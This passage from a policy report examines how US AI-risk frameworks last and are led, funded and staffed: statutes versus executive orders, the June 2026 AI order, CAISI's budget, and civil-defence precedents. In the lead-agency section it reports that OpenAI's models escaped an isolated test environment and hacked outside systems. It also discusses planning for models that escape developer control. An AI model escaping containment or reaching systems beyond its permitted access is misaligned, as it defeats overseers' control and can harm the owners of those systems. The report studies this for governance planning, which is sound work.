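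The statute does slightly worse than the order if it needs two uncertain renewals. If it needs only one, it does better only when the probability of renewal is above about 70 per cent. A drafter who accepts a short sunset clause to get a bill passed may give up most of what the law was supposed to provide.

The result depends heavily on the 40 per cent risk in the year of the change. The illustrative order has a 78 per cent chance of lasting eight years if that risk is 10 per cent, and a 17 per cent chance if it is 80 per cent. Forty per cent is too high for an average order. According to Good Authority, successors reversed only about 12 per cent of orders since Truman, and only 5 per cent of those reversals came in a President's first 30 days. But 40 per cent may be too low for an order that the other party has campaigned against, and older averages may understate the current risk. George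 W. Bush reversed 64 orders over eight years, the most in Good Authority's count, whereas President Trump rescinded more than seventy orders and memoranda with a single order on 20 January 2025.

### Statutes that lasted and statutes that lapsed

One law is an unusually good test of the claim that statute protects a policy. The yearly spending act for homeland security, which President George W. Bush signed on 4 October 2006, included two policy changes meant to last beyond that year's spending. One was the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which had no general end date. The other gave the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants, but only for three years.

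The Post-Katrina Act made FEMA a distinct body within the Department of Homeland Security and barred the Secretary from substantially reducing its functions without a new law. In 2011, President Obama rescinded his predecessor's planning directive, which covered much the same ground as the Act, but the Act's requirement for a national preparedness goal and system still bound him.

The act has outlasted four changes of party in the White House, in 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025. An executive order with the illustrative hazards above would have had about a 9 per cent chance of surviving twenty years with four such changes. That figure doesn't measure what the statute achieved, because a weaker instrument might have lasted too. Congress passed the act a year after a disaster that had discredited the old arrangements, and few later politicians wanted to be responsible for undoing it.

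The act has protected FEMA's existence better than its standards for leadership. Congress required the agency's administrator to know emergency management and have at least five years of executive experience. In 2025 the administration avoided the effect of this requirement without repealing it, by having temporary heads run the agency without Senate confirmation. One of them had little background in natural disasters.

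The chemical programme, known as the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, by contrast, lapsed in July 2023 after almost seventeen years. Congress had extended it several times, once for four years and otherwise mostly for shorter periods. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again, but when supporters in the Senate tried to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, one senator, Rand Paul, objected. The department lost its authority over some 3,200 plants, and Congress had still not restored it more than two years later.

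The House vote suggests that the programme still had support. A permanent law would have stayed in force despite Paul's objection, but because this one had a sunset clause, he could make it lapse just by withholding his consent while the Senate had other business. The department lost the power to inspect plants, demand security plans and have workers' names checked against the terrorist watch list, though it continued to offer voluntary advice.

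Congress let a second security law expire in 2025. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical evidence of cyberattacks with one another or the government. The law had a ten-year sunset clause and lapsed at the end of September 2025, just as the government shut down. The spending bill that reopened the government in November revived the law until 30 January 2026, and a later bill extended it to 30 September 2026.

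Congress had limited the damage in the original text, which kept protecting evidence that companies had shared before the expiry date, so only new sharing was at risk. Even so, short extensions attached to spending bills are a poor basis for a standing arrangement. Before a company shares anything, its lawyers have to check, possibly during an attack, whether the current extension still applies. An AI framework that relied on developers to report dangerous behaviour in their models would have the same problem.

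The White House pandemic office had a different weakness, which was that a President could leave it empty even though he could not lawfully abolish it. Congress created the office without a sunset clause but placed it in the Executive Office of the President, which gave it access to the President but also left its staffing largely to him. The office lost its whole staff in 2025 and has since regained only a few people.

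Outsiders can do little to reverse that kind of neglect. Anyone who sued would struggle to show that an empty planning office had harmed them personally, so the realistic remedies lie with Congress, which can hold hearings or attach conditions to funding. The pandemic office still had its authority after it lost its staff, unlike the chemical programme, which lost its authority but kept some of its experts. A permanent statute protects a framework well from a President who wants to cancel it, but much less from one who ignores it.

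### What one official can end

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it 448 days later. Three days after that, Trump ordered officials to review what agencies had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his new policy. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring developers of the largest models to report to it regularly, but had not finalized it.

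Some of the order's effects outlasted it. Agencies had already finished many of the tasks it set, and the Commerce Department kept its AI testing institute, which it later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The June 2026 order on voluntary scrutiny covers some of the same subjects, and the next President can revoke it just as easily.

The Cyber Safety Review Board ended without the order behind it being revoked. Biden had directed the Department of Homeland Security to set up the board in an order of May 2021. Its members, who came from government and industry, investigated major cyberattacks and published their findings, including a severe report on security failures at Microsoft. On 20 January 2025 the department's acting secretary dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was then examining a Chinese intrusion into American telephone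 networks. Because the 2021 order stayed in force, the change did not appear in the table of revoked orders.

The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council lasted much longer. The Secretary of Homeland Security set it up in 2006 so that companies running power grids, banks and other essential services could discuss threats with officials. It was exempt from the law that normally opens advisory meetings to the public, which made company lawyers more willing to let their clients speak frankly. Secretary Kristi Noem ended it in March 2025. The department was working on a replacement by early 2026, but companies and agencies had lost the legal protection for many of their joint discussions.

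The council existed for nineteen years on the authority of successive department heads, about two years longer than the chemical programme lasted with statutory backing. It survived three changes of party because several administrations found it useful and it needed no vote in Congress. A weak legal form can therefore last a long time if nobody with power over it objects, but its users get no warning of an objection.

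*Persistent Unilateral Action*, a formal model of policymaking, explains how an executive action might earn that kind of tolerance. A group too weak to win a law from Congress may first need help from a sympathetic President. If the President's action strengthens the group, opposition may soften and the policy may last after the President leaves office. Thrower, in *Trump’s executive orders can make change*, takes the more common view that orders are less durable than laws or regulations, but adds that public opinion, Congress and legal limits can make it harder for a President to revoke one. *Between Two Fires* finds that presidents are less likely to alter earlier orders when they face an opposing or united Congress, or high public disapproval.

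Executive Order 14110 had little time to build such support. Some companies did value the infrastructure council, but it still ended. The most promising supporters of an AI plan would probably be agencies that have come to depend on its information and developers that prefer one government contact to several. They can't prevent a revocation, but they can make it harder.

### Combining the forms and watching for trouble

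Officials can split a framework across several documents. The parts a successor would most want to cancel can go into a permanent statute, and the parts that change with the technology can go into an order, a directive or an agency's own guidance. For an AI emergency plan, a short statute could name the lead agency, list the departments that must take part, require a current plan and set a yearly date for reporting to Congress. The thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous would go in the guidance, because a number fixed in law could be obsolete within a year or two.

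If a bill can pass only with a sunset clause, its drafters can still limit the harm. They can let a new power over companies expire while the planning duty continues. They can keep the deadline away from the end of September, when the government's fiscal year ends and Congress is usually busy with spending bills. They can also copy the clause that protected information already shared. A single deadline seven or eight years away is worth bargaining hard for, because two deadlines in eight years do so much harm in the illustrative example.

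Without a comprehensive AI law, federal planning for frontier AI has to rely mainly on executive action and company promises. Officials who write plans under an executive order should assume that a new president may revoke it on inauguration day, which is next due in January 2029. They should finish as much as possible before then, because trained staff, tested procedures and a published method are harder to undo than the order itself.

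The warning signs differ by legal form. An executive order is at risk when the other party's candidates name it among the orders they promise to cancel, or when no agency outside the White House depends on it. The warning signs for a charter are empty seats and a renewal date that passes without comment. A memorandum of understanding weakens when the officials who signed it have left and their successors have never used it. A law with a sunset clause is at risk when its renewal bill is still in committee a year before the deadline. A lopsided vote for renewal in one chamber is weak evidence that a law will be renewed, because the chemical programme had one three days before it expired.

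## Naming a lead agency and keeping leaders involved

A framework can stay in force for years without anyone ready to put it into action. When an emergency begins, the lead agency has to call the other agencies together, decide which plan applies and settle disputes about who does what. Drafters can easily name a lead, but the other agencies may not follow it.

### What a lead agency needs

Above all, a lead agency needs the authority to call meetings that other agencies must attend. That authority should include setting how senior the attendees must be, because it is of little use if agencies can send people who have to check every point with a superior, as they did at the Homeland Security Council's coordinating committee.

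The lead also needs access to the head of government, because cabinet secretaries who disagree have no other common superior. Congress tried to guarantee that access for disasters in the Post-Katrina Act, which makes FEMA's administrator the President's principal adviser on emergency management. But a President can always listen to someone else, and a lead who appeals to him over every dispute will probably lose his attention.

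Turnover also makes it hard to keep leaders involved. Political appointees usually leave with the President who chose them, if not sooner, and the Senate may take months to confirm a successor. A career deputy who stays can tell the newcomer which plans exist, whom to call at other agencies and what went wrong in the last exercise.

Other agencies also need an incentive to take part. When DHS introduced its standard procedure for joint responses, federal grants gave states an incentive, but federal agencies had none. For AI, the best incentive is probably information, such as early test results on new models.

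### Where to put the lead

White House staff can convene almost anyone, and they work close to the President. But there are few of them, most leave when he does, and he can reorganize them without asking Congress.

An operating department has money, legal powers and career officials who stay on. But other departments treat it as an equal, so DHS could not compel them to supply data on their own readiness. Its officials may also concentrate on the part of an emergency they know. Treasury officials, for example, would probably think first of the banks.

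An independent office belongs to no department, so it has less reason to favour one. FEMA was independent from 1979 to 2003, and its standing was highest in the 1990s, when President Clinton gave its director, James Lee Witt, cabinet rank. That standing owed much to Clinton's interest in Witt. In 2003 the government moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security, where its head answered to a secretary with many other concerns. An independent office can lose its access to the President, and then its independence, while its legal duties barely change.

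### The pandemic directorate and the playbook

The best-known dispute over where to put a lead is about epidemic response. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, President Obama brought in Ron Klain, a former chief of staff to two vice presidents, to coordinate the American response. Afterwards the National Security Council (NSC), the President's staff for security policy, set up a permanent Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense. Its first head was Beth Cameron, a biologist.

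White House staff finished the 69-page pandemic playbook in 2016. It lists the questions to ask, the decisions to make and the agencies responsible at each stage of an outbreak, and it covers novel coronaviruses among other threats. The Trump administration at first kept the directorate and appointed Timothy Ziemer to lead it. Ziemer, a retired rear admiral, had led the government's malaria programme under two presidents.

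John Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018 and began shrinking the NSC staff. Ziemer left in May, and Bolton did not replace him. Bolton merged the directorate with the offices for arms control and weapons of mass destruction to form a new directorate for counterproliferation and biodefense, which took over most of the old directorate's work.

Cameron argued in the *Washington Post* in March 2020 that this had left the White House without a senior official whose main job was to watch for epidemics and press the departments to act early. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate after the change, replied in the same newspaper that nobody had dissolved the office. He said the NSC staff had grown too large, the three subjects overlapped, and the biodefence experts had stayed. The administration published a national biodefence strategy in September 2018 and put the health secretary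 in charge of a committee to carry it out. Before Bolton, administrations of both parties had also closed or merged the health-security posts they inherited.

In January 2020 the remaining NSC staff raised the alarm about the new coronavirus, and the White House held meetings on it. On 29 January the administration announced a task force under the health secretary, Alex Azar. Vice President Pence took over on 26 February, and FEMA became the lead for operations in mid-March, so the response had three leads in about seven weeks. Officials used the health department's adapted plan for pandemic influenza instead of the playbook. An NSC official told Politico that the playbook was out of date and that later policies had replaced it, though the current plan drew on its lessons.

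The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Morrison was right that the expertise did not vanish in 2018, and a surviving directorate could not have prevented the faulty test kits that delayed the American response. Cameron's narrower point is harder to answer. After the merger, the senior official for epidemics was also responsible for nuclear and chemical weapons, and the President had to find a new lead while the virus was already spreading. The repeated changes show that nobody had settled beforehand who would lead, though they don't prove that the old directorate would have done better. Congress later created a White House office for epidemics by statute, but that did not keep the office staffed.

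### What a senior leader's attention does for a plan

The Pentagon has tried to involve the Secretary of Defense in war planning early enough to change the plan. *Where Rumsfeld Got It Right* (Dunkin, 2017) describes how this effort began and ended. Under the older method, regional commanders and their staffs spent up to 24 months writing a war plan, and the Secretary saw it only when it was complete. The plan for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had outdated intelligence and assumptions and too few options, but rewriting it would have taken months, so the invasion went ahead with it.

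In 2005 Secretary Donald Rumsfeld introduced in-progress reviews, in which the commander and the Secretary met during planning. The first review of a plan took place after the staff had analysed the task but before they developed ways of carrying it out, so the Secretary could correct a wrong assumption before hundreds of people built on it. The reviews also let the commander say he lacked the forces for what the Secretary wanted, and let senior officials settle disputes with other departments. In a 2008 survey that Dunkin cites, one respondent called the tighter schedule of reviews the biggest improvement the new planning method had brought.

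The reviews then grew too numerous. Over three years, the number of plans that needed the Secretary's review rose by half at the highest level of detail and more than tripled at the next level. Staff prepared long slide presentations and held preliminary meetings with other offices, some a month ahead. The Secretary chaired fewer of the reviews himself. In 2015 the document that had listed which plans needed a review dropped the list, and in January 2016 commanders received guidance to continue planning without reviews. Dunkin says that planners were then working largely without the Secretary's input and that staffs saw consultation with other agencies as a burden.

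He wanted to restore one review, instead of four, for each top-priority plan, with about ten minutes of briefing and thirty of discussion. Other officials would listen, and the Secretary could not send a substitute.

Dunkin was a student at the Naval War College and relied partly on classified documents that outsiders can't check. He shows that the reviews stopped, but offers no direct evidence that the plans written in the following year were worse. His account of how the reviews stopped is more persuasive, because each step he describes made the next more likely. As the reviews multiplied, the Secretary attended fewer of them, and once he was absent they mostly just took up time. Anyone designing an AI plan should probably ask for less of a leader's time than the plan could use, perhaps one short meeting a year on each of a few scenarios.

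### Who leads under the June 2026 instruments

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It deals mainly with cyberattacks that use AI. Three days later he signed a companion directive on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The table covers the tasks that matter most for leadership. NSA is the National Security Agency, a Defense Department agency that does both electronic spying and cyber defence. NIST is the Commerce Department's standards institute.

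| Task | Who leads | Who is consulted or reviews | Due in 2026 | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | NSA, CISA, National Cyber Director | 2 July | Announced 14 July |
| Cyber directives for civilian agencies | CISA | Budget office, national security adviser, National Cyber Director | 2 July | Unclear |
| Classified test of models' cyber abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Commerce through NIST, and White House officials | 1 August | Classified |
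| Voluntary framework for access before release | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Commerce through NIST, and White House officials | 1 August | On time, according to an official |
| Decision that a model is a "covered frontier model" | NSA director | CISA, Defense and White House officials | No date | Unclear |
| New policy on autonomous weapons | Defense | Nobody named | 3 September | Unclear |
| Partnerships to protect AI companies' technology | Defense, Energy, intelligence director and NSA | President's science adviser | 3 October | Unclear |
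| Joint strategy on AI risk in security agencies | Defense, intelligence director and NSA | Four White House offices | 3 October | Unclear |

The division of work is clearest where one official decides. The NSA director alone determines whether a model is advanced enough for the framework to cover it. Three departments design the framework jointly, and the order does not specify who makes the final decision. Specialist readers also differ over which agencies lead. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the lead agency first for each task. For the classified test, it lists NSA first and omits Treasury, which the order names first.

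The Treasury Department did little on AI policy until spring 2026, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government. Then Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day. Bessent is a powerful sponsor for the work, but there is little public information about which Treasury office does it or how many people that office has, so it is hard to tell how much would continue if he left.

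Commerce has the opposite problem. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May the department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A month later the order made it only one of several parties to consult, and the memorandum does not mention it. Yet within weeks of the order, Commerce used export controls, a power that appears in neither document, to restrict foreign access to an Anthropic model. An agency with strong powers can be central in a crisis even if the plan gives it almost no role, and planners may then have to improvise one.

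### Which deadlines the agencies met

The clearinghouse, known as Gold Eagle, launched 12 days late. It is a joint project of the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense departments, meant to let companies and officials find and fix software flaws without duplicating work (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Bessent told senators that an earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days instead of 30 (FedScoop, 2026, *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout*). Under that deadline, Treasury would have been almost seven weeks early. The launch shows only that the lead agency acted. Experts said that the government had promised too much, but that the project could help organizations decide what to fix first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

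A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework on schedule (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). An official also confirmed to CBS News on 3 August that it was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The three co-leads may therefore have met their deadline while the single lead missed its own, which would suggest that shared leadership doesn't always cause delay. But the claim comes from the office that set the deadline, and outsiders can't inspect the framework, which was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

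The order called for agencies to design the framework with AI developers. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's sources. People briefed there told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and doesn't clearly define which models count as state of the art or as a national security risk. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration planned to show the framework only to participating companies. There is a good case for keeping the cyber test secret, since a hostile state could learn from it, but that reason doesn't apply to the name of the office a developer should call.

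It is unclear whether agencies met the memorandum's deadlines of 3 September and 3 October. Several of its products go to White House reviewers before publication, and some may stay classified. The weapons policy is the easiest to check, because the Pentagon published the previous version in 2023.

Neither document names a lead for an AI emergency in its public text. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", covering failures of AI systems and attacks on them, but the published text never uses the term again. A classified annex, due by 3 September, may assign the task. On 21 July, seven weeks after the order, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into outside systems. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) page lists this as the first publicly known incident of its kind. Existing cyber policy assigned responsibility for investigating a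 break-in, but not for deciding whether a developer should stop using the model that caused it.

### Proposals for a federal AI lead

In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed making the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the government's lead agency for AI risks. CNAS also proposed a working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council, that would report regularly to Congress.

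CAISI already knows the subject from testing models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and companies may speak more freely to a standards body than to a spy agency. OpenAI and others have argued, for similar reasons, that a civilian agency should run the tests. But CAISI is a small part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, so its director has little power to summon Pentagon officials or settle a dispute between cabinet secretaries. The proposed working group would supply some of that power, though it would have two leads, and the summary of the proposal doesn't cover what happens if they disagree with each other or with CAISI.

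The NSA has more technical cybersecurity staff and is better able to work with classified intelligence. It is a less obvious choice for biological weapons or for a model that escapes its developer's control. Horizon suggests that the Energy Department's laboratories could take over some of the testing if CAISI's role shrinks, since they have experts in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and can run classified tests.

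The pandemic case suggests separating technical judgement from the power to call departments together. One White House official with few other duties could convene the departments and take disputes to the President. A career deputy in an operating agency could maintain the plan and the contact list. CAISI, NSA and the laboratories would each assess the dangers they know best. A developer would then have one person to call, and that person's office would not need expertise in every danger. But the arrangement would still depend on the President filling the post, and no AI emergency has tested it.

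### The same problem between states

No President can decide which country leads an international effort. At the international AI summits, each host has chosen the agenda instead, and the summit's name and emphasis have changed every time.

| Date | Host | Name | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Severe risks from frontier AI |
| May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
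| February 2025 | France, with India | AI Action Summit | Investment and AI in the public interest |
| February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | Development and wider access |

At the first summit, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In Seoul, leading companies made their safety commitments. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned against overly restrictive rules, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final statement. Each host had good political reasons for its choice of agenda, and a series devoted only to severe risks might have lost the interest of countries that mainly want access to the technology. But no permanent body was responsible for following up on the previous summit's promises, and a new host gains little from doing so.

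The scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park has lasted better. It was renamed the *International AI Safety Report* after its interim edition of May 2024, but Yoshua Bengio has chaired it throughout, and it has a permanent secretariat in the British AI institute. This suggests that a shared project can survive changes of host if someone else is responsible for the work, although a report is much easier to keep going than a promise to act.

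The government testing institutes formed their own network after the Seoul summit. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members and the United States as chair. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute became CAISI. In December 2025 the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

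The network dropped the word "safety" from its name, perhaps to keep the American government involved, since that government had dropped the word from the name of its own institute. The change doesn't necessarily mean that the network had abandoned safety. Its members had meanwhile run several joint tests of models, which needed technical staff more than agreement among their leaders. The network is probably best seen as a way for specialists to share methods, and it has no agreed lead that could direct its members during an emergency.

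### Signs that nobody is leading

An acting head is an early sign, but a common one, since most agencies have one for some months after a new President takes office. Several in a row are a more serious sign, because each has to learn the plan from scratch. CISA was on its third acting director by June 2026, according to Horizon, when the order gave it responsibility for part of the framework. It also matters whether the head has another job. Marco Rubio was both Secretary of State and acting national security adviser when the memorandum put him among the reviewers of the joint strategy on AI risk.

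Having several co-leads is a bad sign when they share the same task, but less of a problem when each has its own. The cyber directive of 2016 assigned the FBI to pursue attackers, DHS to help victims and the intelligence director's office to provide supporting intelligence, so an official could tell whose turn it was to act. The division of work is less clear in newer bodies. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on the choice of a chair for the Super Intelligence Force, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it also has three vice chairs. The Justice Department's own task force has two heads, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). These arrangements need not cause trouble, but someone should ask which leader would be contacted first.

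Missed meetings may be the most useful warning sign, because they can appear before anyone changes the plan. At the Pentagon, the Secretary had been attending fewer reviews for some time before they ended. One absence may only mean that the leader was busy. If the leader sends a deputy twice in a row and other agencies begin to send more junior people, the lead agency is probably losing influence over them. A congressional committee that can't see a classified plan can still ask for the meeting dates and the rank of everyone who attended.

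## Paying for and staffing the framework

A lead agency can call other agencies to a meeting, but Congress funds each agency for its own mission, and an agency head has to answer for that mission first. Time that staff spend on a joint plan mostly benefits other agencies, so it is easy to cut when budgets are tight.

Congress is divided in much the same way. Twelve subcommittees in each chamber write the yearly spending bills, and Treasury, the NSA, CISA and Commerce, which share the work under the June 2026 executive order, come under four different ones. Each subcommittee can ask whether its own agency spent its money well, but none is responsible for whether the four agencies could together handle a model that had escaped its developer. A standing provision in the spending laws also bars agencies from jointly financing an interagency council or committee unless a statute specifically allows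 it. This lets Congress control bodies it never approved, but agencies willing to share a committee's cost may need a law first.

Coordinating from the White House doesn't solve the problem. Congress funds the White House science office through a single account and generally sets no amounts for particular activities, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). The director therefore decides how much money a plan run from that office gets.

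### Four ways to pay for joint work

The simplest remedy is a dedicated budget line, a sum that Congress sets aside for the framework by name. Outsiders can see when the amount falls. But opponents can see the line too and remove it with one amendment, and the money still goes to a single agency.

In a pooled fund, several departments draw on one sum and have to agree on how to spend it. British governments have used such funds since 2001 to prevent and respond to conflict abroad. The need to agree gives departments a reason to plan together, though they may simply split the money the way they did before. The US government's Technology Modernization Fund, which lends agencies money for computer systems, is a looser version.

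Seconded staff, whom one agency lends to another, bring skills that the lead agency could not hire, and they know whom to call at their home agency. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, already relies on borrowed expertise. According to CSET, a 2024 memorandum between Commerce and the Energy Department supports using classified data to test for chemical and biological risks. But the home agency usually decides whether seconded staff are promoted, and it can recall them in a crisis, when both agencies need them most.

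Governments can fund a framework by charging fees to the industry it covers. Owners of nuclear power plants pay for FEMA's work on emergency plans and exercises around their sites, so the programme costs taxpayers very little. Drug companies have paid fees for the review of new medicines since 1992, in return for target dates for decisions. Congress must renew the law behind those fees every five years. A fee on AI developers would also need a law. Only a few companies would pay it, so it would be easy to collect, but the agency would be vulnerable if one of them objected or failed.

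Gifts from industry are a riskier substitute. In October 2026 Britain announced a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The credits may be useful, but a laboratory that depends on them could find it harder to criticize the donors.

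The best start for an AI plan is probably a dedicated budget line for a small permanent staff, with specialists on loan from other organizations to work on particular dangers. Fees on companies could be added once Congress has given the team duties that companies cannot avoid.

### Civil defence

America's longest experience of paying for an emergency plan comes from civil defence, the effort to protect the population from nuclear attack. The Federal Civil Defense Act, which President Truman signed in January 1951, left most of the work to states and cities, with a federal agency to guide them and share the cost. Congress provided much less money than Truman wanted.

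| Fiscal years | President | Requested | Appropriated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 to 1953 | Truman | About $1.5 billion | About $150 million | 10% |
| 1962, extra request | Kennedy | $208 million | $208 million | 100% |
| 1963 | Kennedy | $695 million | Under $130 million | Under 19% |
| 1983 | Reagan | $252 million | About $148 million | 59% |

Part of the difficulty was that the armed services committees handled the basic law while a different committee handled the funding. For most of the 1950s and early 1960s, that was a House subcommittee under Albert Thomas, a Texas Democrat who cut the requests year after year. In 1957 an advisory panel urged President Eisenhower to spend more than $20 billion on fallout shelters, which protect people from radioactive dust but not from blast. Eisenhower preferred to encourage households to build their own.

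Congress fully funded civil defense only once, during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Kennedy used the extra money to start a survey of existing buildings, and officials eventually found shelter space for well over 100 million people, much of it in basements. They put up signs and stocked many of the shelters with water, crackers and medical kits. The next year's request included subsidies for new shelters in schools and hospitals. The House passed a version in 1963, but a Senate subcommittee shelved it in 1964. The government stopped buying supplies in the mid-1960s, and much of the food later spoiled. By the end of the decade, yearly appropriations had fallen to about $60 million, roughly a quarter of their 1962 level.

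Crisis relocation planning was meant to be a cheaper alternative. If war seemed likely, people would leave the probable targets over several days and stay in small towns. Planners worked on the idea in the 1970s, and President Carter endorsed it in 1978. President Reagan made it central to a civil defence programme that would have cost $4.2 billion over seven years, but Congress gave him much less. Many local governments, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, refused to take part, and FEMA had dropped the idea by 1985.

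Congress appropriated little for civil defence partly because hydrogen bombs had made many people doubt that shelters would help. More money would not have made the towns accept the relocation plans, which cost little to write. But funding driven by fear can also disappear quickly. Congress granted the whole request for 1962 and, about a year later, less than a fifth of the request for 1963. In the 1970s, local officials increasingly used civil defence money to prepare for floods and tornadoes, and that work lasted better because it was useful in years without a nuclear crisis. An AI team could likewise make its work useful between emergencies by testing models routinely.

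### The Civilian Response Corps

The Civilian Response Corps had the narrower job of sending police trainers, lawyers, engineers and other civilians to countries coming out of war, and of staffing the Interagency Management System. Congress authorized the corps in 2008. The State Department planned for 250 full-time members who could leave within days, 2,000 standby members in ordinary government jobs, and 2,000 reservists from outside the federal government.

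President Bush asked for about $249 million for fiscal year 2009, and Congress provided $75 million. President Obama asked for $323 million for 2010 and received about $150 million. Funding fell to around $40 million in 2011. The full-time group peaked at roughly 130 people and the standby group at about 1,000. Congress never paid for the reserve. In late 2011 the State Department moved the office that ran the corps into a new bureau, whose leaders preferred a smaller network of experts. The full-time corps was gone within a few years.

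The corps reached only about half its planned full-time strength because it lacked money, but a bigger reason for its end was that no mission depended on it. Iraq and Afghanistan needed thousands of civilians, but the government recruited most of them by other routes, and the corps sent small teams to places such as Sudan. By 2011 Congress had little enthusiasm for rebuilding foreign countries and could cut the corps without stopping any large operation. A fully funded corps might have won a bigger role, but the departments running the two wars had already built their own hiring systems and had no strong reason to give them up.

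### The American AI institute

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). No statute created it or set out its duties. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which let it test their models before release.

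The U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 but stayed in NIST, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after a September 2026 order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes the order.

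The centre received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The statement accompanying the spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research but the centre "up to" $10 million, so the centre has no guaranteed minimum. A loan of $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund raised the centre's resources to about $15 million for the year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

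The administration has asked to raise the centre's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), which uses a slightly higher starting figure than the one usually reported. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so the people running its other programmes would have good reason to want the money back.

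A House bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and authorize $20 million a year for it. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount, then withdrew it. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that limits how much new money a bill can authorize. Congress would still have to appropriate the $20 million. The draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would also let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move the centre or make it a separate agency within the department.

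The federal pay cap also makes it hard to hire AI researchers, who can earn five times as much or more in industry, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. The paper proposes a federally funded research centre, an independent body that works for the government but can pay more competitively. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress that he wanted people to come for temporary "tours of duty". Temporary staff would bring current knowledge, but a response team made up mostly of them would keep losing the people who remembered the last exercise.

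With these resources, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do. Specialists from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the centre convenes.

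CAISI's position has nevertheless weakened, in ways that a larger budget alone would not have prevented. In April the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, reportedly in part because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. The centre also seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted access to it, but with little effect on the decision.

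In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought being closer to the President might bring it more money. Losing three senior people would also be a staffing problem for such a small organization.

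### The British institute

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute at the same time. It too has no statute of its own. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes, so ministers could reorganize it without asking Parliament.

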